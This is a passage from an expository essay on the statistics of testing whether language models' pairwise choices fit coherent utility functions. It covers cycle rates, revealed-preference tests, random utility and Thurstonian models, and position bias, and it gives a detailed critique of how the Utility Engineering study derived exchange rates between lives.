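Suppose she asks about every pair from a list of n options, once each. That makes n(n − 1)/2 questions with two possible answers each. Every ranking of the options produces exactly one set of answers, and there are n! rankings (n × (n − 1) × … × 1). The share of answer sets that fit some ranking, which is also the share without a cycle, is therefore

$$\frac{n!}{2^{\,n(n-1)/2}}$$

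With three options, six of the eight possible sets of pairwise choices fit a ranking, or 75%. The share falls to 37.5% for four options, about 12% for five, and about one in ten million for ten. We learn very little when a model's answers about three options fit a ranking, because random answers would do so 75% of the time. With ten options, the same result would be strong evidence that the model isn't answering at random.

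The test becomes too strict on a long list, though. Someone with a firm ranking of 500 outcomes would probably still make a mistake somewhere in the 124,750 pairwise questions, and one mistake can create a cycle. Researchers therefore often count the *triads*, or sets of three options, whose answers form a cycle. Two of the eight possible answer patterns for a triad are cycles, so a model that answers at random produces cycles in about a quarter of triads.

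If choices were random, about a quarter of triads would contain a cycle, and for a long list that is also close to the maximum. A triad has no cycle if one of its options beats the other two, and such triads are fewest when every option wins equally often. Even then, they make up about 75% of the triads on a list of 500. Cycle rates therefore range from 0 to about 25%, so a rate of 5% is a fifth of what chance would produce and is not as low as it sounds.

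*Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026), which has models choose between films, compares the number of cycles in each model's choices with two baselines. One is a fair coin, and the other is a simulated chooser that has the utilities fitted to the model's own answers, plus random error. A model that produces far fewer cycles than the coin isn't answering at random. If it produces about as many as the simulated chooser, random error is enough to explain the cycles that remain.

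We can't tell from a perfect score what the ranking is based on. Suppose the researcher lists each pair in alphabetical order, and the model always picks the first option. Its answers will fit an alphabetical ranking with no cycles. If she randomises the order of each pair, the same model will produce cycles in about a quarter of the triads. But a model that always picks the longer description would produce no cycles in either case, provided no two descriptions have the same length.

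### Budgets and random shoppers

Economists developed a similar test for choices that involve prices. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) traces it from Samuelson's 1938 work to Sydney Afriat's 1967 theorem and Hal Varian's 1982 testing procedures.

Suppose that on Monday meat costs $1 a unit and tomatoes cost $2, and a shopper spends $10 on two units of meat and four of tomatoes. On Tuesday the prices are swapped, and she spends $10 on four units of meat and two of tomatoes. On each day, the other day's basket would have cost only $8. If she always prefers more food to less, her Monday purchase implies that she likes Monday's basket better, since she could have bought Tuesday's and had $2 left for more food, but her Tuesday purchase implies the opposite for the same reason.

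A basket is *directly revealed preferred* to another if the shopper bought it when the other cost no more. The *generalised axiom of revealed preference* (GARP) requires that if a chain of these comparisons leads from basket x to basket y, the shopper never bought y when x was cheaper. By Afriat's theorem, a finite list of purchases satisfies GARP if and only if some continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function makes each purchase the best she could afford.

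The theorem turns the search for this function into a search for two numbers per purchase, a utility $U_i$ and a positive value $\lambda_i$ for an extra dollar on that occasion. For every pair of purchases i and j, they have to satisfy

$$U_j \le U_i + \lambda_i \, p_i \cdot (x_j - x_i)$$

where $p_i \cdot (x_j - x_i)$ is how much more basket j would have cost than basket i at the prices on occasion i. For our shopper this is −$2 in both directions. Tuesday's basket must then have a lower utility than Monday's, and Monday's a lower utility than Tuesday's, so no such numbers exist.

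We can also measure how badly she fails. When deciding what she could have afforded, we shrink every budget by the same proportion, just enough to remove the contradictions. Afriat's *critical cost efficiency index* is the fraction of each budget that remains. Hers is 0.8, so in a sense she wasted 20% of her money. An index of 1 usually means that the purchases satisfy GARP, but *Revealed Rationality* (2026) points out that it can also equal 1 when they don't, if a basket the shopper passed up would have cost exactly as much as the one she bought.

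*The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gave this test to GPT-3.5-Turbo, the model then behind ChatGPT. In each run, the model decided 25 times how to divide 100 points between two goods, such as meat and tomatoes, at prices that changed each time. Its choices were largely consistent, but how impressive that is depends on how hard the test was to pass.

Some budget tests are impossible to fail. If prices stay the same and only the shopper's income changes, one budget contains the other. If she spends all her money each time, she can't afford the basket from the larger budget when she has the smaller one, so she can't contradict herself even by choosing at random. In 1987 Stephen Bronars proposed measuring a test's *power* by simulating shoppers who choose at random and counting how many fail. Chen and colleagues drew new prices at random for each of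 the 25 decisions, so many of the budgets would have overlapped only in part, giving a random shopper many chances to contradict herself.

*A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis* (2022) describes another measure, for purchases that have already passed the test. It is the smallest change to the budgets that would have produced a violation. If that change is large, the test was weak.

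Reinhard Selten combined power and fit in one score, the share of real choosers who pass minus the share of possible behaviour that would pass. If 80% of models gave answers about three options that fit a ranking, the score would be 80 − 75 = 5 points, because 75% of possible answer sets fit a ranking of three. With seven options only 0.24% do, so the same pass rate would score almost 80. But the score only compares choosers with random behaviour, so models that always chose the longer description would do very well.

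The budget test requires the researcher to state prices and quantities in the prompt. It is hard to apply to questions about parrots or strangers' lives, where there is no budget and no agreed way to say that one option contains more than another.

### Mixtures of rankings

A language model gives each answer with some probability, and a set of probabilities can rule out explanations that no single answer could. *Rationalizing dynamic choices* (De Oliveira and Lamba, 2025) gives the example of a CEO who can invest in a project in two rounds, at a cost of 1 each. If she invests in both, the project returns 4 if conditions are good and nothing if they are bad. A CEO who invests in the first round and then pulls out loses 1, but she may have been rational, because she could have had good news first and bad news later. But if more than two thirds of a large group of CEOs did this, they couldn't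 all have been rational. Each one who pulls out loses 1 and each one who continues gains at most 2, so on average they would have done better never to invest.

For choices between pairs, a random utility model can be described as drawing a ranking at random before each answer and picking whichever option is higher in it. According to *Primary Facets Of Order Polytopes* (2015), Block and Marschak showed in 1960 that random utilities and random rankings allow exactly the same choice probabilities. The chance of drawing a given ranking is the same for every question, unlike in the trick of fitting any set of answers with the alphabet and its reverse, where the theorist could pick the ranking to suit each question.

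That restriction has consequences we can test. In any one ranking, at most two of the statements "x is above y", "y is above z" and "z is above x" are true. Averaging over rankings gives the *triangle condition*:

$$P(x \text{ over } y) + P(y \text{ over } z) + P(z \text{ over } x) \le 2$$

Suppose a language model picks x over y, y over z and z over x, each 60% of the time. These probabilities sum to 1.8, which is below the limit of 2, so a random utility model can fit them. One that fits draws from the rankings xyz, yzx and zxy 80% of the time and from their reverses 20% of the time, with equal chances within each group. If each probability is 70% instead, the sum is 2.1, and no mixture of rankings produces these probabilities.

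A *Thurstonian model*, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone, is a random utility model in which each option's utility comes from a normal distribution with its own mean. In such a model, x beats y more than half the time only if x has the higher mean. If a language model picks x over y, y over z, and z over x, each with probability 0.6, no Thurstonian model fits, because x would need a higher mean than y, y than z, and z than x. The same is true at 0.7. A researcher who finds the 60% pattern can still say that the language model's utilities vary at random, but not that the options have fixed average positions on a scale that explain which one it usually picks.

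Checking the triangle condition for every triad is enough when there are five or fewer options. With six or more, the probabilities must meet further conditions, and *Adjacencies on random ordering polytopes and flow polytopes* (2022) reports that no finite set of simple conditions is enough for lists of every length. For seven options, a computer can search for a mixture of all 5,040 rankings that gives the right probabilities. Ten options have 3.6 million rankings, and 500 have far too many to list.

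### How often x should beat z

If a model usually picks x over y and y over z, how often it should pick x over z depends on what we assume about the noise in its choices.

Suppose a model picks x over y at least half the time and y over z at least half the time. *Weak stochastic transitivity* requires only that it also pick x over z at least half the time. This is ordinary transitivity applied to the option the model picks more often in each pair. *Moderate stochastic transitivity* requires the probability of picking x over z to be higher than the smaller of the other two probabilities, unless all three are equal. *Strong stochastic transitivity* requires that probability to be at least as high as the larger of the other two.

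Si (2026), in *Is Complexity the Problem?*, explains which kind of utility model each condition is equivalent to if the researcher has observed every pair. Strong transitivity holds when the probability of choosing one option over another depends only on the two options' positions on a single utility scale. A Thurstonian model whose options vary independently with equal variance and the softmax formula with one fixed utility per option both meet this condition. The weaker conditions allow some pairs to be harder to compare than others, so that the same difference in utility gives a less decisive choice for those pairs.

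If each option in a Thurstonian model has its own variance, the probability is

$$P(x \text{ over } y) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

where μ is an option's mean, σ² its variance, and Φ the cumulative normal curve. Suppose x has a mean of 0.1 and y a mean of 0, with almost no variance, while z has a mean of −0.25 and a variance of 1. The model then picks x over y nearly every time, y over z 60% of the time, and x over z 64% of the time. This violates strong transitivity, but not moderate. He and Natenzon (2024), in *Moderate Utility*, prove that moderate transitivity is the only testable implication of a broad class of models that includes this one, even when the options' utilities are correlated.

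The table shows what each assumption implies for a model that picks x over y 80% of the time and y over z 60% of the time.

| Assumption | P(x over z) |
|---|---|
| A separate utility function for each question | anything |
| Random utility (any mixture of rankings) | at least 0.4 |
| One ranking, with any noise that leaves the better option ahead | at least 0.5 |
| Thurstonian, free variances | above 0.6 |
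| Any model based on one utility scale | above 0.8 |
| Thurstonian, equal variances | 0.863 |
| Softmax, one fixed utility per option | 0.857 |

The last two rows are so close that telling them apart would take many thousands of answers. The assumptions in the rows above differ much more. If we drew the three probabilities in a triad at random, they would satisfy weak transitivity 75% of the time, moderate 50% and strong 25%. A model that lets some pairs be harder to compare than others, within the limits of moderate transitivity, can therefore fit twice as much possible behaviour as one based on a single utility scale, so a good fit is less surprising.

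Weak transitivity also does little to help a researcher predict answers she hasn't collected. If x is ranked above z, she knows only that the model picks x over z at least half the time, which could mean 51% or 99%. *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) proves that the strong condition is enough to estimate the probabilities meaningfully from noisy comparisons, but the weak and moderate conditions are not.

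When choices violate strong transitivity, the cause may be differences between the people sampled. In an experiment that Si reanalyses, people chose KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time, M&M's over fruit snacks 58%, and KitKat over fruit snacks only 61%. This may be because chocolate and fruit are hard to compare, but people with fixed rankings would produce the same figures if 58% of them ranked KitKat first, M&M's second and fruit snacks third; 3% ranked KitKat first, fruit snacks second and M&M's third; 23% ranked fruit snacks first, KitKat second and M&M's third; and 16% ranked fruit snacks first, M&M's second and KitKat third. Si finds that differences between people are enough to explain the violations in this experiment and in another on judgements of images.

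Small samples also make utility claims harder to test. A fair coin tossed ten times comes up heads six or more times in 38% of cases, so six picks of x out of ten are weak evidence that the model leans towards x. Many tests assume that transitivity holds and look for evidence against it, so small samples tend to pass. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (2026) instead assumes that transitivity fails and requires evidence that it holds.

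### What the softmax formula guarantees

The softmax formula exactly matches a random utility model with Gumbel errors, whatever the logits are. Buchanan and Foster state this as their Proposition 2.1, in which a token's utility is its logit plus the temperature times an independent Gumbel error. For "A" and "B", the match holds because the difference between two independent Gumbel errors follows the logistic curve, which is the softmax formula for two options.

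The match therefore holds on every prompt, including nonsense prompts, because a single question about x and y gives one probability, which one logit gap can always reproduce exactly. Buchanan and Foster acknowledge that the ordering within one prompt is transitive by construction, and that the axiom is substantive only for comparisons across separate menus.

With n options there are n(n − 1)/2 logit gaps, one per pair, but a utility function has only n − 1 independent differences to fit them. Three options, x, y and z, give three gaps and two independent differences, which leaves one testable restriction. The gap between x and z must equal the gap between x and y plus the gap between y and z. Ten options give 45 gaps and nine independent differences, which leaves 36 restrictions.

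These restrictions depend on assumptions about what stays the same from prompt to prompt. Buchanan and Foster assume that a logit is a fixed multiple κ of the option's utility, plus a constant that cancels out because it is the same for every token in a prompt. If κ could differ between prompts, a given difference in utility could produce a logit gap of any size, and only the gap's direction would be fixed. The only restriction left to test would then be weak stochastic transitivity. If the utilities could also differ between prompts, nothing would be left to test. Across separate menus, Buchanan and Foster find that rankings are nearly always transitive, but that the gaps change when they add an inferior third option.

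The temperature, which the researcher usually chooses, also affects whether the triangle condition holds. If a model's logits give the circle of 60% choices at temperature 1, the same logits give 69% each at temperature 0.5, for a sum of about 2.08, which breaks the condition. The model therefore has random utilities at temperature 1 but not at 0.5, although the model itself hasn't changed. Raising the temperature far enough brings any pattern close to 50–50, where the condition always holds. Temperature doesn't affect whether the three forms of stochastic transitivity hold, because changing it moves all the probabilities towards or away from one half without changing their order.

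### Which answers to pool

Because all the evidence comes from comparing answers across prompts, which prompts are combined can determine the result. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026, *Do large language models rank moral values?*) asked five models which of two short scenes was morally worse. Each scene violated one of seven principles, such as loyalty, fairness or physical care. They used six sets of scenes, ranging from more to less severe, and presented every pair in both orders, which gave 12 sets of 21 probabilities for each model. They read the probabilities from the first token of the answer, with any step-by-step reasoning switched off.

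Of the 60 sets, 36 satisfied weak transitivity, far more than the 0.24% expected from random probabilities. But only 13 fitted a random utility model (a mixture of rankings). A set can satisfy weak transitivity without fitting a random utility model when the language model is nearly certain about some pairs and not about others. If it picks x over y 95% of the time and y over z 95% of the time, a random utility model requires it to pick x over z at least 90% of the time, while weak transitivity requires only 50%.

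Wasson and colleagues then averaged each model's 12 sets, as many studies of models' values do, and four of the five averages passed both tests. None of the 12 sets from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash fitted a random utility model, but their average did. Averaging can produce a fit even when no single set has one, and if every set fits, the average must fit too, because an average of mixtures of rankings is also a mixture of rankings. Weak transitivity has no such guarantee, so averaging can create it or destroy it. For example, if P(x over y), P(y over z) and P(x over z) are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9 in one set and 0.2, 0.9 and 0 in another, each set has a clear ranking, but their averages of 0.55, 0.75 and 0.45 form a cycle.

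Averaging over the two orders is justified because it removes a position bias that adds equally to both. Averaging over scenes assumes that an ambassador mocking his own country and a coach's wife holding a bake sale for the rival team are the same option, "disloyalty", in different words. That is a decision about how to describe the options, and the researcher can check it by testing each set separately before combining them. For three of the models Wasson and colleagues tested, including GPT-5.2, the ranking from the averaged answers matched the ranking from none of the 12 sets. *Revealed Rationality* recommends a similar precaution for models that can play different characters: fixing one role for each batch of questions and testing consistency within that batch.

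## Fitting utilities to forced choices

Mazeika and colleagues fit a single utility function over 500 outcomes to thousands of one-letter answers from a model. The fit could have been poor, but for large models it is good. How to interpret it depends on how they collected the answers and on what else could have produced the same fit.

### From answers to a utility function

The outcomes range from the model receiving a kayak or becoming a fry cook at McDonald's to global poverty falling by 10% or an asteroid devastating the Earth. The prompt presents two outcomes as observations about the world and includes the question, "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" The model has to reply "A" or "B". It answers ten times in each order, so every pair produces 20 answers. If it picks the kayak nine times out of ten when the kayak comes first and six times out of ten when it comes second,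 the recorded probability of preferring the kayak is 75%.

Asking about all 124,750 pairs would take about 2.5 million answers per model, so Mazeika and colleagues ask about only some of them. They start with a random set of pairs in which every outcome appears equally often, and fit a first utility function to the answers. They then ask about a batch of new pairs whose outcomes have similar fitted utilities and few comparisons so far, refit the function, and repeat. They favour close pairs because comparing outcomes with very different utilities would add little information. For the same number of questions, utilities fitted this way predicted the model's choices better than utilities fitted to randomly picked pairs.

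One of the authors later wrote that they asked about roughly 2n log n pairs for n outcomes. For 500 outcomes, that is 6,000 to 9,000 pairs, depending on the base of the logarithm. The author recalled that in early tests, the resulting utilities had a correlation of 0.90 to 0.97 with utilities fitted to every pair.

In an optional last step, the researcher takes pairs the language model was never asked about, fills in the answers that the fitted function predicts with high confidence, and fits the function again. These predicted answers may make the estimates more stable, but they can't count as evidence that the function fits, because the function itself produced them.

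The function is a Thurstonian model, in which each outcome has a mean utility and a variance. If x has a mean of 1, y has a mean of 0 and both have a variance of 1, the fitted probability of picking x is 76%. Raising x's variance to 7 lowers that probability to 64%. The fitting procedure adjusts the means and variances until the fitted probabilities are as close as possible to the recorded ones. With 500 outcomes, there are 1,000 means and variances, and fixing the zero and unit of the utility scale leaves 998 numbers to adjust. That isn't enough to match several thousand arbitrary probabilities, so a close fit is evidence that the answers aren't arbitrary.

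### Better fit in larger models

Mazeika and colleagues test the fit by holding back some pairs and counting how often the function, fitted to the rest, predicts the model's choice. This held-out accuracy rises steadily with scale. The measure is coarse, though, because it reduces every probability to a preference for one option. A fitted probability of 51% counts as correct even if the model picked that option 99% of the time. High accuracy therefore supports the order of the utilities, but not the distances between them.

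Cycles also become rarer. In triads drawn at random, the probability of a cycle fell below 1% in the largest models, compared with 25% for random answers. This is impressive because the model answers each question separately, without access to its earlier answers. But three outcomes drawn from 500 usually lie far apart in the ranking, so the result doesn't require firm preferences between close outcomes, or even certainty about distant ones. For example, a model that picks x over y 95% of the time, y over z 95% of the time, and x over z 99.5% of the time gives circular answers in only about 0.7% of cases.

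Lotteries test whether the distances between fitted utilities are meaningful. Mazeika and colleagues estimate the utility of gambles, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, and compare it with the average utility of the prizes, weighted by their probabilities. The gap between the two is smaller in larger models, including when the model has to supply the probabilities itself. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the US presidency in 2028 came out close to a weighted average over the possible candidates. The fitting procedure doesn't force the two to match, so a close match is better evidence of meaningful distances than held-out accuracy is. Gambles with even odds are an easy test, however, because a model that placed every gamble halfway between its prizes, whatever the odds, would pass.

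They also wrote 20 short scenarios in which two starting situations lead to a good or a bad end with different probabilities. In larger models, the utilities of the starting situations came closer to what those probabilities implied. When they substituted implausible probabilities, so that working hard made a promotion less likely, the match was poor. The good fits are more informative because the method can also produce a bad one.

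All these results come from models released in 2023 and 2024, such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok 2 and Llama 3.1 405B, and the prompt made them answer without reasoning first. Those models are now several generations old. The trend may have continued in later models, but we can't infer that from the trend itself.

The method was still in use in October 2026. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, used it to check whether training a model on invented documents damages its preferences. They asked for 12,500 comparisons among 500 items, read the probabilities of the two answers directly, and fixed every variance at 1. The formula then becomes

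$$P(x \text{ over } y) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

This leaves 499 numbers to adjust. Fixing the variances makes the model harder to fit, because choices can match it exactly only if they satisfy strong stochastic transitivity.

Nutter and colleagues summarise each model by its *decisiveness*, the average of |2P − 1| over all pairs, which ranges from 0 for a model evenly split on every pair to 1 for a model certain about every pair. Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba, scored 0.65 before the extra training and 0.33 after the usual version of it. They call this a loss of preference coherence, but indifference would also lower the score, and an agent that doesn't care whether it gets a kayak or a horse isn't incoherent. Their measure of cycles has the same problem, because it gives 25% for a model exactly indifferent between three items. They also randomise the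 order of each pair instead of asking in both orders. If the training strengthened a model's position bias, its decisiveness would fall even if its ranking of the items hadn't changed.

### What the ranking is a ranking of

A model that always picks the longer description never produces a cycle, has 100% held-out accuracy apart from ties, and has a decisiveness close to 1. By these measures it is more coherent than any real model, but it would pick the asteroid over the fall in global poverty because the sentence about the asteroid is longer.

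A researcher who read the ranking would soon notice that something was wrong, but she couldn't tell from how well the utilities fit the choices. Parts of the ranking would look sensible. "You receive $500,000" is longer than "You receive $10", so it would rank higher, as if the model preferred more money.

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeats the procedure with 136 to 168 outcomes at a time and also tests whether the fitted utilities rise with the number of people or animals saved. A model that only ranked descriptions by length would do fairly well on this test too, because larger numbers often have more digits. But it would fail the lottery test, because it would rank an even chance of $100 or nothing above a certain $100, which takes fewer words to describe.

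Other rules would be harder to detect. For example, a model might pick the description with the more pleasant words. It would then rank the asteroid near the bottom and the fall in poverty near the top, and we would have trouble telling this ranking from one based on concern for people. The model might also handle lotteries reasonably well, if a small chance of something good reads as slightly pleasant.

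A model might also give the answers it expects from someone else, such as a typical person or an ideal assistant. Mazeika and colleagues had a model answer as various American politicians and fitted utilities to those answers. The utilities for Bernie Sanders had a correlation of 0.98 with those for Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and 0.13 with those for Donald Trump. One model can evidently produce different rankings when it answers as different people. When it isn't told to play anyone, a good fit shows that it is producing one ranking, but not whether that ranking reflects its own preferences or those it expects from someone else.

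Larger models' utilities also resemble each other more than smaller models' do. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that overlapping training data may be the cause. The similarity makes it unlikely that the rankings are arbitrary, but models that had learned the same habit of preferring pleasant words would also have utilities this similar.

A researcher can find out whether a ranking depends on the outcomes or on their descriptions only by changing one while holding the other fixed. Mazeika and colleagues did some of this using translations, reworded questions and different labels, and reported high correlations between the resulting utilities.

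### Whether "A" means "equal"

Even the best models sometimes give the same letter when the order of the two outcomes is swapped. In pairs where GPT-4o had no clear favourite, it tended to answer "A" in both orders, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". Mazeika and colleagues argue that this is a learned way of expressing indifference. If so, averaging the two orders is appropriate.

They illustrate this with a choice between $3,000 and a car, where GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders. It picked the money both times when they raised the sum to $10,000, and the car both times when they lowered it to $1,000. The model was therefore responding to the content of the options, and its answers suggest that it values the car at between $1,000 and $10,000. The answers don't show that it is indifferent at $3,000, because it would have given the same six answers if it slightly preferred either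 the car or the $3,000 but had a stronger tendency to answer "A".

The earlier test of adding a small benefit would help settle this. If GPT-4o also answered "A" in both orders at $3,500, which it presumably prefers to $3,000, that would suggest a position bias that outweighs small preferences. It could also mean that the model has no settled way to compare cars with money, which would be a gap in its ranking rather than a tie. The jump from $3,000 to $10,000 is too large to distinguish either explanation from indifference.

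Their other evidence, which they consider strong support for the indifference reading, is that averaging over both orders markedly improves held-out accuracy in a wide range of models. But we would expect the same improvement if the models had preferences and a position bias. A utility function over outcomes can't represent position, so answers decided by position count as errors. Averaging removes many of these errors whether or not the model has a preference between the outcomes.

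Order effects are concentrated in close pairs, but a constant position bias would produce this pattern by itself. Buchanan and Foster find that presentation can change how strongly a model favours an option, and that this affects its choices noticeably only when it is close to indifferent. If first place adds 2 to an option's logit, it can decide the answer when the model prefers one option by 0.5 logits. When the model prefers one by 8 logits, it picks that option more than 99% of the time in either order.

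The two readings lead to different utilities. In the earlier example, being x adds 0.5 and being listed first adds 2, so the model picks x 92% of the time when x is listed first and 18% when it is listed second, or 55% on average. We convert this average back into a gap by taking the *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of the ratio of x's probability to y's. This gives 0.21, less than half the true gap of 0.5.

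We can recover the true gap by working with log-odds from the start:

$$\text{gap} = \frac{1}{2}\left[\ln\frac{P(\text{A} \mid x \text{ first})}{P(\text{B} \mid x \text{ first})} - \ln\frac{P(\text{A} \mid y \text{ first})}{P(\text{B} \mid y \text{ first})}\right]$$

In the example, this is half the difference between 2.5 and 1.5, which gives the true gap of 0.5. Averaging the probabilities instead shrinks every gap, but by different proportions:

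| True gap | Gap after averaging probabilities |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 1.05 |
| 4 | 2.74 |
| 8 | 6.68 |

A utility gap of 4 is eight times a gap of 0.5, but averaging makes it look nearly 13 times as large. Averaging doesn't change the order of the outcomes, so held-out accuracy wouldn't reveal the distortion.

If the position bias were 6 instead of 2, the model would pick x more than 99% of the time when x came first and 0.4% of the time when it came second. The average across the two orders would be 50.1%, and there would be about a 95% chance that all 20 answers were "A". Anyone who saw only the answers would conclude that the model was indifferent, but the token probabilities would still show a gap of 0.5.

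The correction needs token probabilities or many answers, because if all ten answers are "A", the estimated log-odds are infinite. It also assumes that position bias shifts the log-odds of "A" by the same amount in both orders.

Position bias can also vary from task to task. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), which replicates political science studies, had a model compare pairs of statements in both orders. Swapping the statements changed the winner in just under 9% of pairs in each of two studies. In one study the model was biased towards the second statement, and in the other it had almost no average bias towards either position. A researcher therefore can't measure the bias on one set of questions and assume it is the same on another. However, the effect on the final scores was small, with a correlation of 0.98 between the two orders.

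Position had a much larger effect in the experiments reanalysed in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), where models chose between human-written and model-written texts. Across 27 runs, position decided the choice on 8% to 84% of items, with a median of 40%. Excluding these items changed the share of choices for the model-written text by 14.5 percentage points on average, and by as much as 42.

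Averaging over both orders keeps the items that position decides and counts each as half a win for either side. If position decides 40% of the items and the model-written text wins 80% of the rest, its average is 68%. Whether 68% or 80% better describes the model's preference depends on whether it is indifferent about the 40%. In two runs of one comparison on the same day, GPT-3.5 picked the first text 11% and then 49% of the time. If choosing by position were a learned way of expressing indifference, it ought to be steadier than that, although GPT-3.5 is an old model and newer ones may behave differently.

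*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* counts each answer that is neither "A" nor "B" as half a vote for each option. A model that refuses to choose between two groups of people therefore gets the same utilities as one that considers them equal, even though refusing to choose is different from being indifferent.

Averaging is still better than using one order, and it preserves the ranking if the bias is steady. But it makes an even split hard to interpret and distorts the distances between utilities. The best-known results from *Utility Engineering* are calculated from those distances.

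### Exchange rates between lives

Mazeika and colleagues asked models to compare outcomes in which different numbers of people from different countries were saved from terminal illness. They concluded that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. In similar comparisons it seemed to trade ten Christian lives for one atheist life, and to value its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

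To get these rates, they first fitted a separate utility to each outcome, such as "100 people from Japan". They then drew a logarithmic curve through the utilities for each country X:

$$U_X(N) = a_X \ln N + b_X$$

Here N is the number of people saved, $a_X$ is how steeply utility rises with that number, and $b_X$ is the utility of saving one person. To find how many people M from country Y are worth as much as N people from country X, we set the two utilities equal and solve for M:

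$$\frac{M}{N} = e^{(b_X - b_Y)/a_Y}\; N^{\,a_X/a_Y - 1}$$

The rate depends on N unless the two slopes are equal, in which case the last factor disappears. Suppose the slope is 1 for Japan and 0.8 for the United States, and that saving one person has the same utility in both. One Japanese life is then worth one American life, but 10,000 Japanese lives are worth 100,000 American ones. We could report a rate of one to one or ten to one from the same two curves, so a rate means little unless we know which N it applies to or how the researchers averaged over N.

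The difficulty remains even when the slopes are equal, because a tenfold rate then requires a utility gap of only a × ln 10, or 2.3a, where a is how strongly utility depends on group size. Suppose the rate is ten to one and both outcomes have a variance of 1. If a is 1, the gap is 2.3, and the model picks the Japanese group 95% of the time when the groups are the same size. If a is 0.1, the gap is 0.23, and the model picks the Japanese group only 56% of the time. If a were 0.05, the same 56% would give a rate of a hundred to one.

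A large exchange rate can therefore come from a strong preference between countries or from a weak response to numbers. People also respond weakly to numbers in surveys. Someone might be willing to pay about the same to save 2,000 birds as 20,000, but we don't usually infer that they value each bird in the smaller group ten times as much.

The same calculation works for anything that affects the answers. In the earlier example, being listed first adds 2 to an option's logit. If saving ten times as many people adds 2.3, the model would trade about seven lives listed second for one life listed first. One critic of the paper suggested estimating a rate of this kind for real models. Most people would call the result a bias rather than a value. But the calculation is the same for nationality as for position, so the reason for treating them differently has to come from something other than the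 calculation.

### The entities that didn't fit

Mazeika and colleagues excluded entities whose utilities fit a logarithmic curve poorly, with a mean squared error above 0.05. This was reasonable, since an exchange rate read off a curve that doesn't fit the data would be meaningless. The exclusion didn't affect the utilities, which they had fitted without assuming any relation between different values of N. One of them replied to critics that nothing had forced the utilities onto logarithmic curves, which is a fair point about the entities they kept.

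Excluding entities whose curves fit poorly is ad hoc if the researchers chose the threshold after seeing which entities it would remove. Even if they chose it beforehand, the remaining curves fit well partly because the poor fits were removed. If the model's answers about an excluded group don't rise smoothly with the number of people saved, that is also evidence against the model having a consistent value for lives.

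An entity whose utilities hardly change with N will also pass the threshold almost regardless of the shape of its curve, because squared error depends on the scale of the utilities. Such an entity has a small slope a, so tiny gaps in utility become huge exchange rates. A mean squared error of 0.05 allows a typical error of 0.22, about the gap that gives a tenfold rate when a is 0.1. Fitting the curve to several values of N averages out some of this error, but a threshold that accounted for the slope would have been safer.

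Mazeika and colleagues made a similar exclusion when they studied how models value delayed payments. They left models without consistent discount curves out of the main analysis. Among the remaining models, they found that larger ones increasingly discounted the future as people do, with a hyperbolic curve. This may well be true of those models, but because of the exclusion, it isn't evidence that models in general have consistent attitudes to delay.

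A critic who reran the code pointed out that some of the fitted utility functions ranked receiving $600,000 above receiving $800,000, although in the critic's experience the models got such comparisons right when asked directly. The author attributed this to noise from asking about only a fraction of the pairs, and said that asking about all of them usually put the sums in the right order. That explanation is plausible. Such noise wouldn't matter much for a ranking of 500 varied outcomes, but it matters more for an exchange rate, because an error between two neighbouring outcomes may be as large as the gap being measured.

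### What the model thought it was choosing

Critics also questioned whether the models understood the question as a choice between lives. The prompt asks which of two observations implies a better state of the world, and doesn't say that choosing one prevents the other. One critic asked GPT-4o-mini to compare saving a person from terminal illness with receiving $30. It picked the money 68% of the time and, when asked to explain, said the money would benefit it directly. The critic suspected that the model was choosing which piece of news it would rather hear. An author who tried the same prompt found that the model almost always chose to save the person. The critic then tried again and got both results at different times.

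If the models are comparing news, a preference for one country's patients need not be a bias. News that an American has been cured of malaria also implies that someone in America had malaria, which is surprising and bad. It is less surprising that a Nigerian had malaria, so news of that cure comes with less bad news. Someone who valued both lives equally could therefore still prefer the news about the Nigerian.

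The author agreed that the model was meant to compare states of the world, but said that terminal illness is common everywhere, so the news wouldn't carry such implications. They added that wording about people "who would otherwise die" made the alternatives clear. But when the critic rewrote the options to state who would die under each, the differences between countries and religions became much smaller. The author also reported that rates moved much closer to one to one when models reasoned before answering, and suggested that models might have one set of values for quick answers and another for considered ones.

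Other critics asked what it would mean for GPT-4o to be "willing to trade off" American lives for Japanese ones. It could mean that the model would recommend that trade in a military crisis, use such weights when comparing charities, or accept more deaths among American workers if it ran a company. A researcher could test each of these by simulating the situation, and the critics didn't expect the fitted rates to predict the results. The author answered that attitudes are worth studying even without evidence of action, and that most people would be worried to hear someone say he hated people from a certain country, whether or not he would harm them. That is a good reason to take the direction of the models' answers seriously, but it doesn't support the figure of ten to one, which depends on the curve, the choice of N and the wording of the question.

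## Experiments that change order, wording, menu or context

In 1981 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked students to imagine that a disease was about to kill 600 people. One group chose between a programme that would save 200 of them and a gamble with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In the first group, 72% chose the sure programme. A second group chose between a programme under which 400 people would die and a gamble with a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. In this group, only 22% chose the sure programme.

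Both groups had the same two options, because if 200 of the 600 live, the other 400 die. No utility function over the number of survivors fits both results, even allowing for random error, because the error would affect both groups alike. A researcher who used only the first wording would have concluded that people avoid gambling with lives, and one who used only the second would have concluded the opposite. Either could have collected thousands of answers without noticing a problem.

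The same could happen with a language model. Researchers can test for it by changing the question and checking whether the answers change.

### Which changes should matter

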